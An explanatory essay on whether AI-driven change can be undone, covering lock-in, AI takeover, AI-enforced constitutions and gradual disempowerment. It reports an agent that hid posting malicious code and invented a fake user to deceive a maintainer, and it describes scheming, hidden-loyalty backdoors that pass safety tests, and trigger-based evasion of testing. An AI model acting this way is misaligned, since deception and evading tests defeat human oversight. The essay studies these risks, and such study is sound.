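# Whether AI-Driven Change Can Be Reversed, and How Societies Can Prepare

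## What it means for a social change to be irreversible

Many people claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will change societies in ways that nobody can undo. The claim appears in philosophy, in reports about AI companies and in local newspapers. The headline of a November 2026 column, The Alpena News' *We gave AI the green light*, ends with "and now there is no stopping it", and the columnist is terrified of what AI could do to the human race. The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION* attributes to Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the view that humanity "has passed the point of no return". That wording is the news site's, while Altman himself used the image of an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing comes back.

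Statements like these tend to mix three claims. A change is irreversible if nobody can undo it once it has happened, and inevitable if nobody can prevent it. Calling a change harmful is a value judgment, which can be warranted whether or not the change is permanent or avoidable.

Calling a social change irreversible is vague without saying who would have to undo it, whether they would want to, and what they would have to give up. In a broad sense, a change is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if everyone who could would find the sacrifice too great. This definition covers several quite different situations.

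### Some terms from the debate about AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A highly capable system that nobody used would not qualify, because the term refers to AI's effects rather than its ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Some definitions are stricter. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) assumes a system that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability.

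An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. Better AI would speed up the research, which would produce still better AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that nobody can say exactly how much this would speed up progress. Campaigners often use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for AI that improves itself. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit it until developers can do it safely. An intelligence explosion matters to irreversibility because it would leave societies less time to reconsider changes. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), expects AGI to bring society many new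 technologies within years or decades, which could quite suddenly narrow the range of possible futures.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are available for anyone to download, copy and run. If a company keeps a model's parameters private, it can withdraw the model by switching off its own servers, but it cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model that run on other people's computers.

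### Four senses of "irreversible"

Some changes are physically impossible to undo. If a fire destroys the only copy of a letter and nobody remembers the text, no amount of money can recover it. Human extinction caused by AI would be irreversible in the same way. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually, but this would not bring humans back.

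In other cases, people could undo the change but won't, because it would take too much effort. A familiar example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, describes as a suboptimal layout for typing in English. Typists could all switch to another layout, but each would have to relearn how to type, and manufacturers would have to change together with their customers. These obstacles would keep QWERTY in place whether or not it is much worse than the alternatives. Recalling a popular open-weight model is also possible in principle, but it would be far harder, because somebody would have to find and erase every copy, on private machines in every country. This kind of irreversibility can end, because the effort required can fall. If most people dictated their text, for example, the keyboard layout would stop mattering.

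Some changes persist because the people who could easily undo them will not. A party that wins office under a lopsided voting system usually has the votes to reform that system, but often leaves it alone. Similarly, a government whose police and army consisted largely of AI systems loyal to it could give up power at any time, but everyone else would be practically unable to remove it. MacAskill counts cases like this among the central ones people have in mind when they worry about permanence. They show that we need to specify who could reverse a change when we ask whether it is reversible.

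Finally, people can sometimes leave a situation without returning to the one before it. A couple can divorce, but neither partner becomes a person who never married. Suppose a translation agency replaces its translators with software and regrets it ten years later. It can easily cancel the software, but by then the old staff have retired or changed trades, and the students who would have succeeded them have studied something else. The agency would have to build a new department out of beginners, which may in time be as good as the old one or better.

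A single episode can contain several of these at once. The Nazis promised a thousand-year empire, but as Finnveden and colleagues note, it lasted twelve years before Germany lost the war. Nazi rule was reversible, but the people it killed could not be brought back, and Germany did not return to what it had been in 1932.

These distinctions matter because each situation calls for a different response. Money or better tools can make an expensive reversal affordable. If a ruler is unwilling to reverse a change, money does little, and reversal depends on politics. If a loss is physically irreversible, the only useful efforts are those made before it happens.

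### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone differently. The Alpena headline illustrates this: somebody gave a green light that they could have withheld, and it is now too late to withhold it.

A textbook model called Pólya's urn makes the idea exact. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is put back along with another of the same colour. As the draws continue, the share of red balls approaches a fixed number with probability one. Before the first draw, that number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The early draws largely determine it, and their results are random. Late draws have little effect because adding one ball to ten thousand barely changes the share.

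Lock-in is a point after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before it. The most careful definition comes from Finnveden and colleagues. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if two things hold:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability.

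The definition of lock-in uses the uncertainty of an imaginary, extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and still treats things like the weather as random. Lock-in happens when that observer's forecast narrows. If the definition used our own uncertainty, we could lock in the future just by learning more about it.

The urn shows that a change can meet this definition even when nothing blocks its reversal. Suppose that after a hundred draws the urn holds 71 red balls and 31 blue. There is now roughly a 95% chance that the long-run share of red will be within nine percentage points of 70%. A long run of blue is still possible, but it is now very unlikely, which is enough for the change to count as irreversible.

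Other writers define lock-in differently. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord described it as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that we would then have to specify who lacks the ability to change them. This is hard to do for a machine built to dislike certain changes, because it is unclear whether the machine is unable to make them or unwilling. Formation Research instead defines a lock-in as a situation in which some feature of the world stays the same, within reasonable error bounds, for a long time. The group accepts that this definition includes the Great Wall of China, but limits its interest to features of human culture, such as values and the distribution of power.

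MacAskill finds the word awkward because it suggests a state that society cannot escape, which leaves out rulers who could change course but never do. Defining it by persistence causes other problems. A loose standard for what counts as the same state persisting makes almost everything locked in, while a strict one excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. The definition also misses events that have a large, lasting influence without fixing society in one state. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its system of government might change many times afterwards, but which country it was could still shape everything that followed.

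MacAskill considers the 2022 definition the best available, partly because it handles such cases. But under that definition, lock-in is a large amount of predictable path dependence, and no clear line separates the two. He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably alter how good the future will be.

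MacAskill also roughly estimates that events this century should reduce the variance (a measure of spread) in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through events other than human extinction or a loss of power to AI. In the urn, the first draw happens to reduce the variance of the long-run share by exactly a third, from 1/12 to 1/18. That draw matters more than any later one, but most of the uncertainty remains after it. Someone who accepts MacAskill's estimate should therefore consider this century extraordinarily important but not expect it to settle the future.

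Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their definition. It does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current opinions from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind.

When these philosophers discuss the lock-in of values, they mean for at least millions of years. A skill that vanished for eighty years and then came back would be negligible on that scale, but the loss would be permanent for nearly everyone alive when it vanished. Much of what people fear from AI is irreversible on the scale of a human lifetime. Some writers use the same vocabulary to mean something else. The political scientist Carl Öhman, for example, argues in *AI isn't the future, it will trap us in the past* that AI systems give the past too much power over the present because they learn from records of what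 people have already done.

### Irreversible, inevitable and harmful

A change can be inevitable but temporary, like winter, or irreversible but entirely avoidable, like the burning of that letter. Much of the case for caution about AI rests on the second combination. *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026), a September column in the Irish Times, agrees with the Alpena columnist that there may be no second chance, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that slowing innovation is the right decision even though it will be hard, practically and politically. That advice makes sense only if the change is avoidable.

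The same goes for some of the people most alarmed about AI. Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. In *Statement* (2026), he warned of catastrophic risks from uncontrollable systems but rejected as a misperception the idea that "AI-driven dystopia and death are inevitable". He was responding to a week of diplomacy at the United Nations, during which 22 political leaders signed the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), demanding that AI remain under human direction, oversight and control. Their demand suggests that they think losing control of AI is avoidable.

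An irreversible change is not necessarily bad. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to secure basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent later. The United States Constitution can be seen as a welcome example of path dependence. MacAskill notes that its liberal values have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries and have gained influence.

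A serious difficulty with good lock-in, however, is that people can be wrong about which values deserve it. People who owned slaves might have thought their values worth preserving forever, and future generations may think some of ours nearly as narrow-minded. Formation Research takes this worry from MacAskill and concludes that the safest candidates for lock-in are commitments that keep correction possible, such as never banning criticism. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but even such a commitment needs somebody to interpret it.

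 That helps only up to a point, because somebody still has to decide what counts as criticism.

Someone can also be sure that a change is permanent but unsure whether it is bad. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, expressed uncertainty about the harm when he said it "might be" that we would have been better off never developing AI, a remark TechRadar used in the title of *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*.

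### What people expect to be irreversible

The most common examples of irreversible change are released knowledge and released AI models. A much older example is Japan's attempt to give up guns. Finnveden and colleagues recount that Japan almost completely suppressed them while it was fairly isolated, but that its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Japan had given up guns, but people in other countries still knew how to build them.

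A second worry is lost skills, where the usual fear is that people could leave the new state but not regain the skills they had. A third is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They did not say that such a surrender would be permanent, but their position suggests they think so, since it would be strange to give up the benefits of superintelligence for ever to avoid a temporary setback.

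The last candidate is entrenched power. Past rulers who wanted permanence mostly failed to get it. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god but one and built monuments with names meaning they would last forever. After his death the old religion gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could remove several of the causes of such failures, but they are claiming only that this would be feasible, which leaves open how likely it is. Formation Research knew of no concrete case in which AI had enabled or led a lock-in, so the argument about entrenched power rests on forecasts.

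People hold four broad views about those forecasts. The first is that humanity could permanently lose control to AI systems, or to a small group that commands them, within a fairly short period. The second is that people could lose influence step by step, without any such decisive moment, as AI replaces them in one role after another. This process is known as gradual disempowerment. People who hold the third view agree that the change can't be reversed, but expect societies to adapt to it and largely benefit. The fourth view is that AI is a normal technology, and that its diffusion (its spread into everyday use) is slow enough for people to notice and correct their mistakes.

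## The view that control could be lost once and for all

In November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano opened three evenings of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone trying to stop them, including the American president, would have as little success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover. Even if nobody did, he would regard it as more or less "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

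His estimate of the risk depends on what developers do. He told the audience that if they go as fast as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". A week later, speaking as a private citizen to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. The 10% figure allows for some slowing, and Christiano said the risk would be significantly higher without it. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) also records his estimate of about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. These are one expert's judgments, and retellings can easily drop their conditions. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), for example, gives a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead, but omits the three-year limit.

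Christiano worries because of how developers train these systems. As Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, this training rewards a model for scoring well, which is different from teaching it to help people, and models are learning to game the grading. His example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a public site for software projects. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid what it had done and invented a second user to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. People can reward only what looks good to them, so a model whose deception gets past its graders will earn high scores for it.

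Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from a similar worry in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson, a critic, paraphrases them as arguing that even if we know how evolution or training shaped a mind, we can predict little about what it will want in other circumstances.

The Claude incident is good evidence that a current system will sometimes deceive people to finish a task. It is much weaker evidence of a coming takeover, which would also require a system that could defeat everyone trying to stop it. Christiano expects an intelligence explosion to produce such a system, and he doubts that developers could pause halfway through. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into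 the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company stopped for safety reasons, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now, until their security is better, but concedes that few people share this view.

### Why a takeover would be irreversible

No human could undo a takeover as Christiano defines it. The AI systems could, but they would probably have reasons not to. *Here Are The Pathways*, a Formation Research founder's map of routes to lock-in, gives the standard explanation. A system with almost any objective has a reason to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve that objective. It also has a reason to behave well while people are watching. Researchers call this scheming when the system does it to gain trust that it will later abuse. By the time people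 discovered the system's real aims, it might have enough autonomy to make its position very hard to reverse.

Christiano worries that people would be permanently excluded from control, which could happen even if the world kept changing. AI systems might fight each other, or their goals might change, without humans ever regaining influence. Finnveden and colleagues explicitly leave open whether stable institutions would be possible after a takeover.

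How bad a permanent takeover would be in the long run also depends on the quality of the civilisation that follows. MacAskill points out that a civilisation of AI systems would probably keep growing after it had disempowered or killed humanity. Calling this a loss for the distant future therefore requires judging that their civilisation would be worse than ours. He suspects that most readers will think so. That judgment matters for the objections below.

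### A constitution that AI enforces

People could also lose control to other people. *Here Are The Pathways*, whose author calls its ideas slightly outdated, describes one way this could start. Someone with access to the training of a widely used AI system gives it a hidden loyalty. The system passes its safety tests because the loyalty affects its behaviour only in particular situations. Once the system runs critical infrastructure, the person it is loyal to uses it to seize political control, then uses AI surveillance to make organised dissent nearly impossible.

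Dictators seized power long before AI, but they could not keep it forever. *AGI and Lock-in* explains how somebody might. The argument begins with a dominant power, which might be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, that has no military rival and wants to make a constitution permanent. MacAskill summarizes the method in four steps.

First, the dominant power aligns an AGI with the constitution, meaning that the system understands the text and aims to enforce it. The text alone would not be enough, because it cannot settle cases that its writers never imagined. For example, the writers of the Bible recorded too little of their views for anyone to find out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology creates. An AGI that had questioned the founders at length about borderline cases could rule on new ones.

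Nobody yet knows how to align an AGI reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version of the problem. The AGI would need only human-level ability. The dominant power could ban competing systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to check its own. Its founders might also accept a system that only mostly shared their values, because the alternative would be trusting generations of human successors who might share fewer of them.

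Second, the dominant power gives the AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI could run the country, or an army and police force of AI systems could obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. No general could then launch a coup by winning over the troops, and a general strike would not stop the state from functioning. The state would still have to prevent people from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for parts of space it did not govern.

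Finnveden and colleagues think that even constant surveillance of every person would be affordable, though stability would probably require far less surveillance than that. In 2022, eight Nvidia A100 chips rented for about $10 an hour and together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. If an AGI could run on those chips, assigning one to watch each person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 per person per year. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so another decade of similar declines would reduce that cost to between about $300 and $15,000.

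Third, the dominant power stores copies of the AGI in many places. Computers can repair small errors by comparing copies and going with the majority. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, independently of the others. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 1 in 3,400, and with five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, which they aren't when an earthquake destroys a whole data centre. Copies on different continents protect against such local disasters, leaving only worldwide catastrophes and deliberate attacks. The worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions of the last hundred million years did most of their global damage by blocking sunlight, and a society of machines with nuclear power could keep running until the skies cleared.

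Fourth, the dominant power uses the original AGI to check its successors. Perfect storage preserves the original, but an AGI that governs for centuries has to learn a great deal, and learning could change its values if they are mixed up with its other habits of thought, as human values seem to be. So the institution reloads the original whenever it faces an important decision or doubts a successor. MacAskill compares this to Americans consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the Constitution instead of relying on the US Supreme Court's interpretation.

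The original would have to learn how the world had changed before it could judge anything, and its judgment might depend on who informed it. The institution could therefore start many copies, give each the arguments in a different order and have them discuss the answer. It could also test successors in simulated emergencies, but a disloyal system might behave well until it saw a signal that testers could not fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. Testers would then need to inspect the system's internal workings, or place it under supervision whenever something unprecedented happened. If one topic kept dividing the copies, the institution could forbid that topic. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy and halt technological progress to prevent new dilemmas.

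Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about preserving information and defending against disruption solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, but think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely.

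A single dominant power may not be necessary. Two countries could sign a treaty and build AI systems to enforce it, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would uphold the treaty. MacAskill thinks both sides might want some such treaties, because they would avoid the damage of war.

### What used to bring regimes down

Rulers have tried for millennia to make their power or beliefs permanent, sometimes through violence. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. But the victors could not make their own order permanent. MacAskill argues that technology could remove the obstacles that stopped them.

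One of those reasons is death, which eventually forces a dictator to hand over power to successors with their own ideas. Digital minds need not age, and AI-driven medicine might stop ageing in humans. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of himself, and filling the party leadership, the police and the army with copies. The evidence on how much death has mattered is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Both could be right if most dictators lose power for other reasons and death is the main threat only to the few regimes that are otherwise secure.

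Values also change because children do not inherit them exactly. After AGI, most new minds would probably be AI systems, whose makers could choose their preferences, and parents might gain similar control over their children's preferences. A dictator could then have citizens who sincerely supported the regime, and would not need informers or prison camps. The same technology could also stop values from changing in a democracy. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that designed its successors to share its morals could end that progress.

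People might also stop changing their minds within their own lifetimes. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A zealot could choose to be certain of a religion forever, whatever the evidence. Social pressure might push ordinary people to do the same with whatever opinions were respectable at the time. Some of these choices would remove any wish to reverse them, as when people decide to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey.

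New technology has also disrupted established social orders. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such disruptions would stop at technological maturity, the point at which a society has invented every major technology. Long before that, better forecasting would help rulers avoid the mistakes that led many of their predecessors to lose power.

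The remaining threat is other people with power of their own. A world dictatorship would remove that threat, and any other concentration of power in a few hands would reduce it. MacAskill thinks a dictatorship would probably be particularly bad because the people most likely to become dictators are more likely than others to be sadists or psychopaths, and because nobody could force a dictator to listen to opposing arguments.

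Even several rival powers could reach a permanent stalemate if defence became much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but MacAskill thinks the distance between star systems might give their defenders a lasting one. Whoever settled a star system first could keep it indefinitely, so the rules for dividing them up would be extremely important. He also thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, because a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way.

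None of this shows that anybody would want to lock in a society. Finnveden and colleagues suggest one reason leaders might, even if they had no wish to rule forever. If AI accelerated technology and politics enough, a human lifetime might contain as many wars and upheavals as several past centuries. Leaders who only wanted to survive for a normal lifespan would have to make the world much more stable than usual, and once they had achieved that, further stability might take little extra effort.

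### How ten secure years could become a million

A regime would not need all these technologies at the start. Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably hold power for ten years. In that time they develop the means to hold it for another twenty, and during those twenty, the means to hold it for another forty. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling, the first seventeen add up to more than 1.3 million years.

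The idea depends on how quickly the risk of losing power would fall, which MacAskill does not estimate. With a constant 5% risk in every decade, the regime would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. Each round is twice as long as the last, so with a constant 5% risk per round, the risk per year would keep halving. The regime would then have about a 42% chance of completing all seventeen rounds, though it would still lose power eventually. If the risk began at 10% and halved with each round, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

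The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone was able to build permanent institutions. A government that could stay in power until it had the technology to build them might already have secured permanent control. MacAskill thinks AGI is close enough that escape velocity is achievable today.

This is part of the reasoning behind MacAskill's estimate, mentioned earlier, that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. That estimate is consistent with a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing. It is also consistent with certainty that the century will settle a little, leaving the range of outcomes about 18% narrower as measured by the standard deviation.

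This view depends heavily on AGI arriving. In 2025 he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI, on one definition, by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at over one in three. He thinks the mechanisms he describes are likely enough to be worth preparing for, but he is not confident that they will appear.

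### Whether the effects would last

No past regime has managed anything like this, which is the obvious reason for doubt. MacAskill replies with the analogy of a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. The analogy shows that a long period of change can end, but not that ours will. His earlier book *What We Owe the Future* compared society to molten glass that will cool and set. The review *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) called the book's claim that history moves from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity" contentious. His newer argument relies less on such a pattern because it mostly concerns technologies that nobody has built. It is therefore harder to refute with historical examples, though they also offer it little support.

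A more philosophical objection is that, over very long periods, later events outweigh the effects of our actions. People who say this often make an exception for human extinction, which seems bound to matter forever. MacAskill argues that extinction is less exceptional than they think, partly because he thinks another species would probably replace us. If none did, he thinks there is still about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos. If both chances are one half, human extinction would leave our region empty only a quarter of the time, so preventing extinction would mainly affect who lives here.

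He then turns to AI takeover, which many of the same people want to prevent for the sake of the distant future. A takeover would probably leave a civilisation behind, so they must believe they can predict whether a human or an AI civilisation would be better. If they can do that, it is hard to see why they couldn't also compare a world dominated by America with one dominated by China. This is a good argument against treating takeover as a special case, but it doesn't work against somebody who thinks the effects of a takeover would also fade over time.

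### Competition and drift

Rivalry between societies is probably the most serious obstacle to lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replies to criticism on this point from Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*. He concedes that technology seems much less likely to end attacks from outside than to end ageing or natural disasters, but he gives reasons why it might. The first country to automate research could turn a head start of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries' lead. The major powers could also agree to divide up the galaxy and leave each other alone, or defence might turn out to be easier than attack.

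Karnofsky adds that competition might make the future more predictable. If societies kept fighting over resources, the most aggressive and hardest-working minds could populate most of the galaxy. He reads the criticism on *Overcoming Bias* as implying something similar, a world of beings who do almost nothing but work. Such a future would be as hard to escape as one imposed by a ruler, even though no ruler would have chosen it. Karnofsky is far from confident in all this, and says that most of his case for this century's importance would hold even without lock-in.

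Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. His main precedent is agriculture, which spread under competitive pressure without anybody deciding that it should. He finds only three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders. These closely resemble MacAskill's conditions for lasting control. If both are right, the conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future could also let somebody take lasting control of everyone's future.

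In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) objects to MacAskill's proposals for international rules that would limit competition and leave time for moral reflection. He argues that a central power strong enough to enforce these rules could freeze the world's values much sooner than competition would. In *Will World Government Rot?* he raises the opposite possibility, that global government might cause the whole world system to decay.

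Hanson also doubts that immortality would make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, but their values change greatly. Software has no natural lifespan, yet programmers constantly change it, and it "consistently rots". These are better comparisons for an AI-run state than Akhenaten's Egypt. Finnveden and colleagues can answer part of the objection, because no firm can reload its founder to check on the current management. Software is the harder case, since exact copies of an old program survive and still become useless as the systems around them change. A regime with an AI-enforced constitution could avoid this problem by stopping the world around it from changing, but only if it had no rivals who might overtake it. Hanson's two objections are therefore connected, because a regime has to adapt if competition continues, and adapting exposes it to drift.

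Even so, Finnveden and Karnofsky both suggest that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society has to keep avoiding it century after century but may be unable to undo it once chosen. If the chance of lock-in were one in a thousand each year, it would be more likely than not to happen within about 700 years. A society could escape this only by permanently lowering the yearly chance, which Finnveden and colleagues note would itself be a kind of stabilisation.

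### Alignment and outside shocks

Some other assumptions are about shocks. Alien civilisations could overthrow even a perfectly run state, but neither Hanson nor Finnveden and colleagues expect to meet any for about a billion years, so aliens only limit how long "forever" could be. Computer security is a more practical worry. Finnveden and colleagues say that a hack might do worldwide damage in a highly centralised world but not in a more divided one. Some constitutions would also be less stable than others. For example, a state that promised to obey its citizens and not to interfere with their beliefs would face an awkward choice if new technology led those citizens to want a different state.

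The largest assumption is that AI can be reliably aligned. A group can use AI to rule for a million years only if the AI stays loyal to it, and Christiano doubts that developers can achieve this for superintelligence soon. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of letting people control it. Evidence that alignment is difficult therefore makes AI takeover more likely but permanent human dictatorship less likely, so estimates of the total risk should not combine the highest estimate for each.

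Defenders of the view can reply that control is lost either way, because somebody may entrench their own rule if people solve alignment, and AI systems may take over if they don't. But the systems could instead remain too unreliable to enforce a constitution for centuries and too limited, or too well guarded, to seize power. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that ordinary human politics would survive if developers kept building ever more capable systems without solving alignment, though they accept that humans could agree not to build them.

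## The view that human influence could drain away gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seeking power, as in a takeover, or any person seeking it, as in a lasting dictatorship. Companies, governments and private citizens would hand one task after another to AI systems that did it better or more cheaply, and each decision would look sensible to whoever made it. Together, these decisions could leave humans unable to command resources or influence what happens, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

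A "gradual" loss of influence could still happen within a decade. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a long endorsement of the argument, Mowshowitz cites an estimate of five to ten years and thinks the point of no return could easily come sooner.

### Why institutions have served people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a more important but less noticeable influence because institutions cannot run without them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers. Even a dictator needs police officers who turn up for work and obey. An institution that treats these people badly enough eventually stops working, so even leaders who don't care about them have a reason to look after them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud,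 a co-author, told 80,000 Hours.

AI would remove that reason if it could do nearly all the work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgment too, which would leave displaced workers with no harder job to move into. Their argument depends on this premise, because if people kept doing work that institutions could not get elsewhere, institutions would still have an incentive to treat them well.

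### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. By spending what they earn, people decide most of what the economy produces. If AI did the work, workers would lose most of that income. Companies that kept a human checking every decision would lose business to companies that did not. The change could begin before the technology was ready, because few people will spend years training for a job they expect a machine to take.

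Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe version of the result. In the mild version, people get richer through investments or state payments while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks wealthy.

Culture has also depended on people. Harmful ideas have often spread, but communities that adopted ruinous practices tended to fail, and the practices died out with them. That limit disappears if AI systems can create and pass on ideas by themselves. A small early case is "Sydney", a volatile, sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data. Models from other companies could later take on the same character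 after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI models can easily reproduce it.

Human culture could flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before but remain marginal in the countries around them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models today, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams produce work that reflects human values less well but sells better, important work could drift away from those values while humans are still doing part of it.

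Governments also depend on their citizens because soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Automation would reduce that dependence, as it would for a dictator with an AI army, but ordinary governments would have good reasons to automate too. AI administrators could be faster, cheaper and less corrupt, and rival countries would be adopting them. At first, citizens might get lower crime and better services. They might also get AI-drafted laws that nobody could follow without AI assistance.

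The obvious remedy is to use one of these systems to correct another. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this would work. Influence between the systems can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes. A rescue can also move the problem somewhere else:

- If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.
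- If the state protects people from manipulative AI-made culture, it gains power over how they understand the world.
- If voters get more direct power over the state, whoever shapes culture gains more influence over the state through them.

### Where the loss becomes irreversible

Kulveit and colleagues warn of an "effectively irreversible" loss, but they give no date or level of automation at which it would become so. They list such thresholds among the questions researchers still need to answer. Their account does suggest that the decisive step is the loss of people's means of correcting the state. As long as a state needs its people, they can strike or, as a last resort, revolt. A state with AI surveillance and AI police might predict unrest and stop it before it began. Citizens who then wanted to undo the earlier steps would have no way to force anyone to do it.

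*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to regain it. Figures showing that AI makes most decisions could support the claim that people have lost influence, but they would provide little evidence that the loss is permanent.

Mowshowitz uses a looser standard, asking whether humanity has any way out that it would plausibly be willing to take. He thinks the last one may have closed when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model r1 in January 2025. People could still reverse such a loss by changing their minds, since it would result from their unwillingness to act.

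### The intelligence curse

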